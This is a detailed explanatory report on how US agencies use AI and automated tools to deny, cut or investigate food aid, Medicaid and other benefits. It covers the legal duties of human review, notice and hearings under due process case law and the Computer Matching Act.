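# Human review and notice when AI helps deny, cut or investigate government benefits

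## How a benefits decision is made and where AI enters it

Public agencies decide who receives food aid, health cover, disability pay and unemployment pay, and many now use software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to help. An adverse decision is an official decision to deny, reduce, suspend, end or reclaim a benefit, or to impose a penalty. United States and European Union law governs who may make an adverse decision, what the agency must tell the person affected, and how that person can challenge it. Much of that law relies on human review, in which an official who can change the outcome examines a decision before or after it takes effect. The errors a reviewer can catch depend on where in the process the agency uses the software and what information the software passes on.

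### Who runs which program

In the United States, the Social Security Administration, a federal agency, runs retirement and disability benefits. States run the other large programs under federal rules. These include Medicaid, which pays for health care for people with low incomes; unemployment insurance; and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps. SNAP helped more than 37 million people buy groceries in March 2026 (Lieb, 2026, *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*, Associated Press). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees SNAP, but state agencies "certify households," in USDA's words, which means they decide who qualifies and for how much.

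This division of labor determines which laws apply. The Administrative Procedure Act and the White House budget office's guidance on AI bind federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but do not directly govern a state food aid office. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds both, and a state office must also follow the federal rules of the program it runs. In the EU, a welfare agency must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

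### One case, from application to investigation

When a mother of two who works changing shifts at a supermarket applies for SNAP, three kinds of software could be used on her case. A rules engine applies eligibility rules written by people, without learning from data. It uses her household size, rent and wages to compute whether she qualifies and for how much. A risk-scoring tool produces a number, usually learned from past cases, that estimates how likely her case is to contain error or fraud. This score reflects how closely her case resembles earlier ones, not whether she meets a rule. A language model, trained on large amounts of text, can read her documents, answer questions and draft letters, but it can also produce false statements that read fluently.

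At the application stage, software mostly collects information and sorts applications. USDA's 2025 memo to the states, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, lists a Kentucky chatbot that explains how to apply and a New Mexico bot that registers an application when the eligibility system already has a record of the applicant. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model to streamline the start of an unemployment claim. A risk score could also set the order in which workers open new files. None of these tools decides who qualifies, but a chatbot that wrongly tells a mother she earns too much may stop her from applying, which would leave her with no decision to appeal.

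Verification comes next. She uploads pay stubs and a lease, and the agency compares them with wage records and other data. Michigan scans such documents with text-recognition software and has staff check the result. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarizes an article on Medicaid by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who consider language models adept at extracting facts from a scanned pay stub and at setting uncertain cases aside for a person. Errors at this stage affect later steps. If the software reads two weeks' pay as one week's, the agency's figure for her monthly income roughly doubles, and the rules engine then applies every rule correctly to the wrong number. When two sources disagree, the system may raise a flag, which signals that the case needs attention but is not yet a decision.

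The eligibility decision usually combines a rules engine's calculation with a caseworker's approval. A language model can help the caseworker with the law. Government Executive (2026) described a tool that answers questions such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, cites its sources, and suggests next steps. Other software can check the case just before approval. If the agency turns the mother down, it must send her a notice of what it decided, why, and how to challenge it. She can then ask for a fair hearing, an administrative appeal before an official who did not make the decision.

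After approval, households file periodic reports and renew their benefits. According to USDA's memo, a bot in Illinois processes a periodic report by itself if the household reports no change, and creates a task for a worker if the report is incomplete or something has changed. Georgia's bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a worker reviews the case and recertifies the household. Medicaid agencies also expect the most strain at renewal. States must now check Medicaid eligibility at least twice a year, and Stanford Health Policy counts six agencies that have committed to AI tools and 21 more that are considering them. Mello and Nagireddy advise against using AI for judgment calls, such as whether a person is "medically frail" and so exempt from the new work requirements.

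Suppose the supermarket then gives the mother more hours. A match against wage data picks up the extra pay, the rules engine recalculates her benefit, and the agency reduces or ends it. Software can also start reducing or ending a benefit on its own. Texas runs a bot that compares death records with its SNAP files and, on a perfect match, automatically sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. This use is narrow and follows fixed rules, and it is the only one on USDA's list in which the software itself sends an adverse decision.

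Finally, the agency may conclude that it paid her too much. It can reclaim the money as an overpayment or, if someone suspects that she hid the extra hours, make a fraud referral, which sends a flagged case to investigators or prosecutors. A risk score can help choose which cases to refer. Most errors have more ordinary causes. Nevada officials told The Nevada Independent that the most common are shelter costs nobody verified, income that changes between renewals, and clerical mistakes by caseworkers. Software that treats such discrepancies as dishonesty can falsely accuse many people of fraud, as Michigan's unemployment system MiDAS did to about 40,000 people.

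### Four arrangements of software and official

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks nine uses of AI in an unemployment claim by their probable influence on the outcome. They range from gathering documents into one file, to checking draft decisions for errors and flagging claims as suspected fraud, to deciding a claim with no human involved. For legal purposes, it helps to reduce these to four arrangements, which differ in what happens when the official does nothing.

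| Arrangement | If the official does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | There is no decision, and the system has not proposed one | The tool that answers caseworkers' policy questions |
| The system recommends | The proposed outcome waits for approval | Georgia's bot, which prepares a renewal for a worker to certify |
| The system decides unless stopped | The outcome takes effect | A hypothetical queue of terminations that go out at month's end unless a worker cancels them |
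| The system decides alone | The outcome takes effect, and no official has the case to consider | Texas's death-record bot; Illinois's bot for reports of no change |

A program can move between rows without any change to its code. If an agency doubles each worker's caseload, or starts asking workers to justify every override (a decision to depart from the system's output), a tool that recommends begins to work like one that decides unless a worker stops it. Two failures can produce this change. Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without examining the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it can affect an official who has read the whole file. More time per case may prevent rubber-stamping but do little for automation bias.

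Martin and colleagues use their spectrum to argue against a single set of safeguards for every AI tool in benefits work. They argue that requiring public consultation or a right to opt out for software that spots blank form fields would slow down agencies that already serve people badly. The record supports their view of current service. In 2022 nearly half of SNAP denials rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice, and the share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97 percent before the pandemic to below 60 percent at its height. The spectrum is harder to apply to error checking, which they place toward the low-influence end. A check that prompts a worker to reread a pay stub has little influence, but if the worker simply accepts whatever the check reports, it has nearly as much influence as a preliminary decision. Martin and colleagues recognize this danger and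 want agencies to test the worker and the software together, and to keep examining random samples of the system's output.

### What states use now

For SNAP, states are buying AI to check for errors. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies before a worker approves a case. The department told States Newsroom that MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Vertex AI supports both generative AI and other machine-learning models, so the platform alone does not show which kind MiCARA uses.

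In March 2026 David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee that MiCARA had carried out 17,500 pre-certification reviews in three months. That number is usually reported alongside about $150,000 in potential errors, but two reports differ on how many reviews the sum covers. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026), which draws on an investigation by Rebecca Plevin for Proof News, attributes it to all 17,500, or less than $9 per review. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes Knezek's testimony more closely. He said the tool had caught "more than $150,000 worth of potential payment errors" in about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 each. Neither report gives the number of potential errors that workers later confirmed. State officials have not disclosed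 how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so nobody outside the department can tell how many correct applications it has delayed for a second look.

The department says that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". By that account, MiCARA informs decisions or at most recommends them. Whether it works that way in practice depends on details that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch requested in July 2026. Its letter, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asks among other things for the procedures governing staff review of flags, and whether staff see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A worker who sees only "possible income error" has to redo the whole calculation to find out whether the flag is right. The letter also asks whether Michigan obtained federal approval. USDA's 2025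 memo requires states to get that approval before they use AI in SNAP, and to explain how they will monitor the tool's accuracy and audit its individual actions when someone appeals.

Nevada instead spent about $1 million on a product from the analytics company SAS that scores the state's SNAP cases every month by the likelihood of error and the dollars at stake, so that workers can review the riskiest cases first. By comparison, the state's quality control team reviews a sample of about 160 cases a month. SAS reported that caseworkers using the scores identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months, and Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Both claims are self-reported, and neither SAS nor Nevada gives figures on how many cases were flagged correctly. SAS also expects its model to get better at telling unintentional errors from fraud as it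 receives more data, which would make a tool bought to improve accuracy useful for choosing fraud suspects too.

West Virginia paid $876,000 for its AI program, according to *14K West Virginians have lost food assistance* (Kersey, 2026). Blake identifies the program as the same SAS technology and reports that the state expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce SNAP errors. In August 2026, seven Democrats in the state's congressional delegation objected to what they called "new and relatively unproven technology".

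### What the payment error rate rewards

These purchases follow from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law Congress passed in July 2025. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of it. The payment error rate is the percentage of benefit money that a state pays out above or below the correct amount, which federal and state reviewers estimate from samples of cases. States with a rate between 6 and 8 percent will pay 5 percent of benefit costs, those between 8 and 10 percent will pay 10 percent, and those above 10 percent will pay 15 percent. States may use their 2025 or 2026 rate. USDA (2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion. Nine states were below 6 percent that year. States at 13.34 percent or higher, such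 as Alaska and Oregon, get extra time.

Because the charge rises in steps, a small drop in a state's error rate can save it a lot of money. Missouri, at 8.7 percent, would owe about $150 million a year on $1.5 billion of benefits, by Lieb's calculation. At 7.9 percent it would owe half that. West Virginia, at 6.69 percent, is close to owing nothing instead of about $27 million, and Nevada has been facing a possible bill of $52 million. Software that costs a million dollars is cheap compared with these sums, even if it removes only a few errors.

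The payment error rate leaves out wrongful denials. Suppose the correct benefit for the mother of two is $400 a month. If the state pays her $460 or $340, that is a $60 error, but if it wrongly denies her application and pays nothing, the rate counts no error. The state agencies' own association, APHSA, says so in *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) agrees. A state can also lower its rate by correcting underpayments, but in a complicated case, where any amount it pays might be wrong, a denial is the safe choice for the budget. Seth DiStefano of the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy told Kersey he fears states are already denying such cases, which often involve children living with grandparents or other relatives. This has not been established. National enrollment fell by nearly 5 million in the year to March 2026, but the same law expanded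 work requirements, and the total does not separate the two causes.

USDA measures wrongful denials separately, through the case and procedural error rate. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* defines an error as an inaccurate or procedurally incorrect state action in denying, suspending or terminating benefits. For fiscal year 2024, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81 percent, with Michigan at 49.83, Florida at 54.99, West Virginia at 40.93 and Nevada at 30.40. A correct denial with a defective notice can count as an error, so these rates don't measure how many rejected people were eligible. They do show that many denials involve errors before any AI tool is used. A state could use its new error-checking software to check denials as well as payments, but the 2025 law gives it no financial reason to.

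## Notice and a hearing: what the US Constitution requires

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fifth Amendment applies this rule to federal agencies, and the Fourteenth applies it to the states. Due process concerns how an agency reaches a decision, so an agency with a sound reason to end a benefit still violates the Constitution if it gives the person no fair chance to respond.

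### Why a benefit counts as property

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this guarantee to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case brought by New York City residents whose payments the city had ended or was about to end. The majority reasoned that the law entitled everyone who qualified for welfare to receive it, so the state could not withdraw the payments as if they were a gift. Justice Hugo Black dissented because he found it hard to believe that a payment could be someone's property when the government denied that the person qualified for it.

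New York already offered some protection. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss it with that person first. If a supervisor agreed that aid should end, he sent a letter giving the reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and to submit a written statement. Only after the payments stopped could the recipient get a full hearing in person. The Court ruled that this was too late for people on welfare, because a wrong decision could take away "the very means by which to live" while they waited. Before ending welfare, an agency must provide:

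- timely notice that details its reasons;
- a chance to answer orally and to question opposing witnesses;
- an impartial decision-maker, who may have dealt with the case before but took no part in the decision under review;
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, with a statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on.

Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the agency does not have to supply one. The Court insisted on an oral hearing because many recipients could not write effectively, and because they could not adjust a written statement to address the official's concerns as they came up. Suppose wage records show that the mother of two earned more in December. At the hearing, she can explain that the store gave her holiday shifts that have since ended. If she has to guess in writing what the agency found suspicious, she may never mention the shifts.

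Black also objected to the cost, since the state would have to keep paying people its officials believed to be ineligible and could rarely get the money back. The majority accepted that some of this money would be lost, but thought that prompt hearings could limit the loss and that the state had its own interest in not cutting off people who qualified.

First-time applicants have a weaker constitutional claim. *Goldberg* concerned people already receiving aid. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), a case about farm loans, the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants have the same protected claim. Some federal appeals courts have recognized such a claim where the law requires an agency to pay everyone who qualifies. If the state denies the mother's first SNAP application, the program's rules still give her a notice and a fair hearing, but she has no existing payments to keep while she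 waits.

### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later the Court declined to extend the full *Goldberg* hearing to Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them for chronic anxiety and back strain until the agency concluded that he could work again. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

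1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take the benefit away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

All three favored the government in Eldridge's case. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and the Court thought that a worker who lost them could often turn to other income or public help. The decision usually rested on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. The agency had also told Eldridge its tentative conclusion and let him respond before it stopped paying. A hearing in every disputed case would have added staff costs and payments to ineligible people. The Court therefore allowed the agency to stop the benefit before holding a hearing, even though a final decision could take more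 than a year.

Justice William Brennan dissented, calling the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He pointed out that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Congress has since let many people keep their disability payments during an appeal.

The same three factors apply when an AI tool recommends ending someone's benefits. Suppose a tool compares the mother's SNAP file with wage records, finds higher pay in the records, and recommends that the state end her food aid.

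Her interest is close to that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, because SNAP pays for food and goes only to households with low incomes. The *Mathews* majority named food stamps among the other help that a disabled worker might receive, but someone losing food stamps cannot rely on that help.

To judge the risk of error, a court would need to know how often the tool is wrong about cases like hers. A tool could be accurate overall but often wrong about people with changing shifts, whose pay in one month is a poor guide to their pay in the next. She or her manager is also a better source than a database on whether her extra hours will last.

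Under the second factor, courts also consider what each safeguard would add. If a worker reviews every recommendation before the notice goes out, the value of that review depends on the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. Suppose the tool recommends 1,000 terminations a month, 50 of them wrong, and a worker spends 20 minutes reviewing each recommendation. The reviews take about 333 hours. They protect 30 households if the catch rate is 60 percent, or about 11 hours of review per household protected, but only five if it is 10 percent, or about 67 hours per household. A court that assumes reviewers catch most errors could therefore greatly overestimate the safeguard's value.

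The government's burden varies just as widely. Reviewing every case takes staff time, and continuing benefits until a hearing means paying some people who no longer qualify. Printing the wage figures in the notice costs little if the software already stores them. Courts have sometimes required far more expensive changes to notices. In *Ford v. Shalala* (1999), a federal court in New York required specific reasons for cuts to a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, even though that meant reprogramming computers for up to two years.

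These facts strongly support giving recipients a detailed notice and a hearing before their SNAP benefits stop. The case for human review before every notice depends on measurements the agency may not have made.

### What reversals on appeal can and cannot show

Eldridge's supporters argued that the agency's record on appeal proved its first decisions unreliable. The figures before the Court ranged from 58.6 percent to 3.3 percent, depending on which decisions went into the calculation:

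| Reversal rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 58.6 percent | Reversals among decisions that people appealed after the agency had already reconsidered them |
| 12.2 percent | All reversals, as a share of all denials |
| 3.3 percent | The same, leaving out reversals at the reconsideration stage |

The 3.3 percent figure excluded reconsideration because that stage produced about 75 percent of the reversals and typically took only two months. The U.S. Supreme Court treated all these numbers as relevant but "certainly not controlling". People could add evidence at every stage, and the agency ordered new medical examinations in 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases, so a reversal might reflect evidence the first official never had.

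Reversal rates, whether high or low, are also an unreliable measure of error because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an agency ends 1,000 people's benefits, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of those 100 people appeal, as do 20 of the 900 whose benefits ended correctly. If every appeal is decided correctly, the reversal rate is 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Those 40 reversals are 4 percent of all terminations, while the true error rate is 10 percent. The 67 percent figure is too high because people with good cases were more likely to appeal, and the 4 percent figure is too low because 60 of them never did.

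An agency can do better by re-examining a random sample of its decisions, including uncontested ones. The same caution applies to appeal statistics from current programs, but a high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, as it was in Idaho.

### Idaho: a budget nobody could check

Idaho's Medicaid program sets a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who lives at home or in the community instead of in an institution. In 2012, when about 3,600 people took part, some of them sued over cuts to their budgets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* explains how the state's software produced the budget amounts.

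An assessor interviewed the person and a relative or guardian, then recorded how much help the person needed with eating, using the toilet and other tasks. The software began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it began with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After further adjustments, it produced her budget and automatically copied that figure into a notice.

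Idaho had built the tool from past cases using statistical software, so the tool did more than apply amounts that officials had chosen. The state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth. Many of the others had mismatched Medicaid numbers or missing information, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The area around Caldwell was underrepresented. Idaho knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little.

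Idaho staff used to reconsider the software's figures, and they increased 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered before the state abolished the process. That figure probably overstates the tool's error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for reconsideration. The state's own estimates were more useful, and they showed that between 10 and 15 percent of participants might receive inadequate budgets. Idaho argued that the average person spent less than the tool allowed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill answered that an adequate average does not help the hundreds of people whose budgets are too low. He held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of property and so violated due process.

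The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) reported that Winmill also rejected a notice in 2014 that listed factors that might have affected a budget without identifying those that had. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, agreed that an earlier version was inadequate. It held that a notice must contain enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense".

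Idaho's third attempt came closer. It let the assessor tick a box to say she had "observed or verified" a change, such as an improvement in the person's ability to dress. But an assessor could tick that box after relying entirely on someone else's account, and the person would not know what to dispute. Winmill required her to explain what she had relied on. Both sides accepted that Idaho did not have to attach the evidence.

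People still needed that evidence for an appeal. Part of the budget came from scores in a copyrighted assessment booklet, which participants could look at but not copy or use at a hearing. Its publisher feared losing sales and wanted to stop people from preparing answers. Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors and found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these concerns. This was especially so because a protective order could limit who saw the booklet, and participants needed only the relevant parts. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that calls its AI tool a trade secret, although a court would still have to decide which parts of the tool a person needs to see.

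The court ordered Idaho to produce four plans within 90 days:

- to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals;
- to find each person a competent representative before confirming a cut;
- to define "health and safety", the standard for increasing a budget;
- to improve the tool and test it regularly.

A separate agreement gave participants and the public the right to inspect the state's budget methods, models and tools. The parties then settled the main claims in 2016, and Idaho promised to develop a new tool. In the meantime, people could keep their budgets from the earlier system if those were higher.

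Idaho has struggled to replace the tool as ordered, and it missed a June 2022 deadline. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) found the state in contempt, although Winmill acknowledged that it had made serious efforts. Idaho had chosen an assessment for the new system, but the publisher refused to release the user's manual. When the court ruled that participants could have the manual, the publisher stopped working with the state, which had to start again. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, Idaho has still not introduced a fair new system. A state that buys a tool without securing the right to disclose how it works may later have to choose between keeping its vendor and meeting its constitutional duties.

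### Alaska: a score with no explanation

In 2006 Alaska began using a standard form to decide how many hours of help at home Medicaid would give people who could not bathe, cook or use the toilet alone. A nurse visited each person and scored hundreds of items on the 13-page form. The state then set weekly hours in a separate service plan. In nine months it reduced services for 901 people and ended them for 102.

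The letters about reductions stated the new hours and enclosed the service plan, but left out the scored form. They said the state had "authorized" services and did not use the word "reduction", so people had to compare the letter with an older plan to learn that they had lost hours of care.

In *Baker v. State, DHSS* (2008), the Supreme Court of Alaska rejected the state's argument that people already understood the process because a nurse had interviewed them. Medicaid rules require written notice, and the interview did not let people check the completed form for mistakes. The state also argued that it had no calculation to disclose, because nurses used human judgment rather than a formula. The court replied that the state must still show, as far as feasible, "how and why" it reduced someone's care.

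To decide whether the state should have sent the form, the court considered four questions:

- Did the information play a role in the decision?
- Would it help the person understand the reduction?
- Would it let the person check the assessment?
- Would it help the person prepare an appeal?

The court answered yes to each question and found that copying a form was not an unreasonable burden. It reversed the ruling that had upheld the letters and sent the case back for further proceedings. Alaska had to include the form or provide the same information in another way.

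Together the two cases support a practical standard that a notice should give enough detail for the recipient to find a mistake. SNAP offices commonly calculate monthly pay by multiplying two-weekly pay by 2.15 or weekly pay by 4.3. If software treats the mother's two-weekly paycheck of $900 as weekly, it calculates her monthly pay as $3,870 instead of $1,935. She cannot find the mistake if the notice says only that her income is too high, but she can if it lists the employer, the paycheck, the period it covered, the monthly total and the income limit.

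A risk score would not justify ending SNAP, because a case's resemblance to earlier cases with errors is not a legal ground for doing so. If the score only prompted a worker to open the file and the worker then confirmed the higher pay, the pay is the reason and belongs in the notice. If the worker relied on the score in deciding what to believe, *Baker*'s four questions favor disclosing the score as well.

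These rulings do not bind every court. *Baker* binds only Alaska's state courts, and the 2016 Idaho decision came from a trial court. In *Garrett v. Puett* (1983), the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee upheld notices that omitted the calculations. Other courts have declined to apply *Garrett* because it involved a change in the law that affected many people at once. That distinction makes sense for AI tools that assess people individually, but states could still cite *Garrett* when new software changes everyone's benefits together. In Arkansas, a court decided a dispute over a care-hours algorithm based on how the state had adopted its rule.

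### The rules for food aid and Medicaid

Federal regulations set deadlines for applying these constitutional principles. The main SNAP rules are 7 CFR 273.13, on notices, and 7 CFR 273.15, on fair hearings. For Medicaid, 42 CFR 431.206 to 431.214 cover notices, and later sections of the same part cover hearings and continued services.

| | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Usual notice before a cut or termination | At least 10 days | At least 10 days |
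| Time to request a hearing | 90 days | Up to 90 days, as the state decides |
| How to keep benefits during the appeal | Request a hearing within the notice period | Request a hearing before the cut takes effect |
| If the person loses | The state can reclaim the extra benefits | The state may seek to recover the cost of the services |
| Usual deadline for the hearing decision | 60 days | 90 days |

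A SNAP notice must explain the proposed action and the reason for it in easily understandable language. It must also include the household's right to a hearing, how to get help, and whether benefits can continue. According to the Supreme Court of Alaska's summary of the Medicaid rule, a notice must state the intended action, the reasons for it, the specific regulation that supports it, the right to a hearing, and the circumstances in which benefits continue. SNAP hearing officials must be impartial and must not have been directly involved in the original decision. Households may examine the documents the agency plans to use.

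The shorter deadline matters most to the mother. If she asks for a hearing on day eight, she normally keeps her food aid until the decision. She can still get a hearing if she waits until day 40, but her benefits will already have stopped. The warning that she may have to repay the money could put her off asking for continued benefits, even if she is right.

SNAP has another gap at renewal. The state approves a household for a fixed period, and continued benefits last only until that period ends. If the state wrongly rejects the mother's renewal, her position is much closer to a new applicant's. States already use several tools for renewals, so this limit affects cases where software is likely to play a part.

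Medicaid agencies may shorten the notice period to five days if they have facts that indicate probable fraud and have verified those facts, where possible, through another source. An agency that shortened a family's notice period because of a high risk score would struggle to show that it had the required facts about that family.

A deadline helps only if someone can enforce it. In Alabama, 21 claimants sued the state's unemployment agency in state court to make it act, alleging that it had left claims and appeals undecided for long periods. One of them, Derek Bateman, said the agency had never scheduled his appeal hearing despite repeated emails and calls. Alabama's courts dismissed the case because the claimants had not finished the agency's appeal process, even though they said the agency was delaying that process.

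In *Williams v. Reed* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The claimants had sued over delays under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state officials for violating their federal rights. The majority held that a state cannot block such a suit in its own courts by making people complete the delayed process first. The ruling is narrow. It neither decided whether Alabama's delays were unlawful nor set a maximum waiting time, and the Court warned that people who sue over due process before completing an agency's procedure will usually lose unless they are challenging their inability to complete it.

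### Whether a human must make the first decision

The Constitution gives people a much clearer right to usable reasons and a hearing before an official than to a human first decision. *Goldberg* requires a hearing before benefits stop, but that may be well after the first decision. The U.S. Supreme Court added in a footnote that due process does not demand two hearings, so a state that keeps paying until a full fair hearing needs no preliminary one. The opinion does describe caseworkers and supervisors, and an oral hearing makes sense only if the person listening can change the result. But nothing in it clearly forbids a state from letting software send the first termination notice, if the state continues benefits for everyone who appeals in time and then holds a proper hearing.

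The later cases support the same conclusion. In Idaho, a human assessor supplied the information, and software calculated each budget and put it in the notice automatically. Judge Winmill found constitutional faults in the tool, the notice and the appeals. He ordered better software and regular testing but did not require officials to set the budgets themselves. In Alaska, nurses made the assessments, but the state still had to explain the results.

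*Mathews* supplies the best argument for requiring human review before the hearing. The Court let disability benefits stop before a hearing partly because the first stage was careful. A physician and a trained evaluator assessed each case, the recipient could respond to the evidence, and a federal examiner then checked the conclusion. If an agency replaced those people with an AI model and still stopped payments before a hearing, it would have to show that the new procedure was reliable enough under the same three factors, rather than simply rely on the result in *Mathews*.

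That argument also matters for people who never appeal, because the first decision is the only one they get. In *Vargas v. Trainor* (1974), a federal appeals court worried that people tend to assume a government agency is right, so its mistakes go uncorrected. In litigation over Michigan's MiDAS system, people said they had lost money without a meaningful chance to respond. A court could find that an error-prone tool needs human review before its notices go out, or it could decide that better data, regular testing or a clearer notice would prevent more errors for the same money.

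Human review can also fall short of due process. After Idaho abolished its reconsideration process, two program managers handled the first stage of every appeal. They could raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the agency had defined the phrase, and the court found that one manager's criteria rested on her own judgment. People who lost received no reasons. Winmill required written standards and an explanation, because an unexplained human judgment is no easier to challenge than an unexplained number.

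## Recommending and deciding: who may issue a denial

No general federal statute prohibits a machine from denying, reducing or ending a public benefit, and the courts have not settled whether the Constitution does. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that a human should decide all but trivial or routine cases, but he knew of no top court that had ruled on whether due process requires this. The existing limits come from a 1988 law on comparing databases, the rules of individual programs and a few state laws. White House guidance on AI adds duties for federal agencies only. Whether a person must decide the supermarket worker's case therefore depends on which program she is in and which database contained her wages.

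### Acting on a data match

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 comes closest to a general rule. Federal agencies have compared their databases since at least 1977, when the welfare department checked federal payrolls against welfare records to find government employees receiving improper payments. Congress came to worry that agencies were acting against people because of inaccurate information (Ortiz, 2022, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*).

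The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 552a*, applies to adverse decisions that result from a covered match. Before an agency suspends, reduces, ends or finally denies a benefit, it must:

- verify the information independently;
- send the person a notice that states its findings and tells her she can contest them;
- wait until her time to respond has run out, which means the program's own deadline or, if it has none, 30 days.

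To verify income, the agency must investigate the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. Suppose a match shows $9,000 in wages under the mother's Social Security number for one quarter. The agency has to find out in which months she earned the money and whether she earned all of it, since someone else may have used her number.

The House committee that revised this rule in 1990 saw it as a guarantee of human review. Ortiz reports that the committee wanted to stop computers from affecting people's rights "without human involvement" and rejected any general presumption that information from a computer is correct. But those words come from the committee's report, and the Act itself requires the agency to verify the information without saying that a person must do it. A court could therefore rely on the report to require verification by an official, or keep to the text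 and accept software that checked the wage record against a second source.

The Act allows an exception through the Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials at each federal agency that takes part in matching. The board can waive independent verification if the information only identifies the person and gives the amount of benefits another agency pays her, and if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. The Social Security Administration (1997) tells its staff to verify all other data from a match. If Social Security reports that it pays the mother a survivor's benefit, the state could, with a waiver, reduce her food aid without checking the figure, but it would still have to send a notice and wait.

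The Act covers comparisons that involve a federal agency's records. If Nevada or Michigan checks its food aid cases against the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of jobs and wages, the Act applies. If the state uses its own wage records or a commercial payroll database, the Act doesn't apply, and the mother has to rely on SNAP's verification and notice rules. Her legal protection can therefore depend on where the agency found her wages. The Act also leaves out many tax matches, fraud matches by the federal health department, and matches that criminal investigators run after opening a case on a named person.

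Enforcement is uneven. An agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe the recipient is not verifying them, but it may have little way of knowing. According to Ortiz, the Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which matches the Act covers, partly because the White House budget office's guidance was unclear. The budget office proposed guidance on the 1990 changes in 1991 but never issued a final version.

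The current administration has made it easier to match records through Do Not Pay, a Treasury Department portal that agencies use to screen people against several databases before paying them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) set the terms for a four-year waiver of the written agreements that the Act normally requires for each match. States that run federally funded programs can also use the waiver. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) then announced that the Treasury intended to issue the waiver.

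The waiver leaves the duties to verify and give notice in place, and agencies must still publicly announce each new matching program. But an ordinary matching agreement must include any assessments of the records' accuracy, and anyone can request a copy. States and agencies that use the waiver must instead sign a data sharing agreement with the Treasury. The budget office requires that agreement to include verification procedures but not accuracy assessments. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to learn how often the data are wrong before people start receiving notices.

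### Decisions reserved for civil servants

Several programs require merit staff, civil servants hired for their ability and protected from political pressure. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces the requirement to 1939, when Congress imposed it on unemployment insurance and other programs after reports of late payments and incompetent political appointees. Congress extended it to food stamps in 1977. The requirement was meant to keep out patronage, and later private contractors, so applying it to software takes some interpretation.

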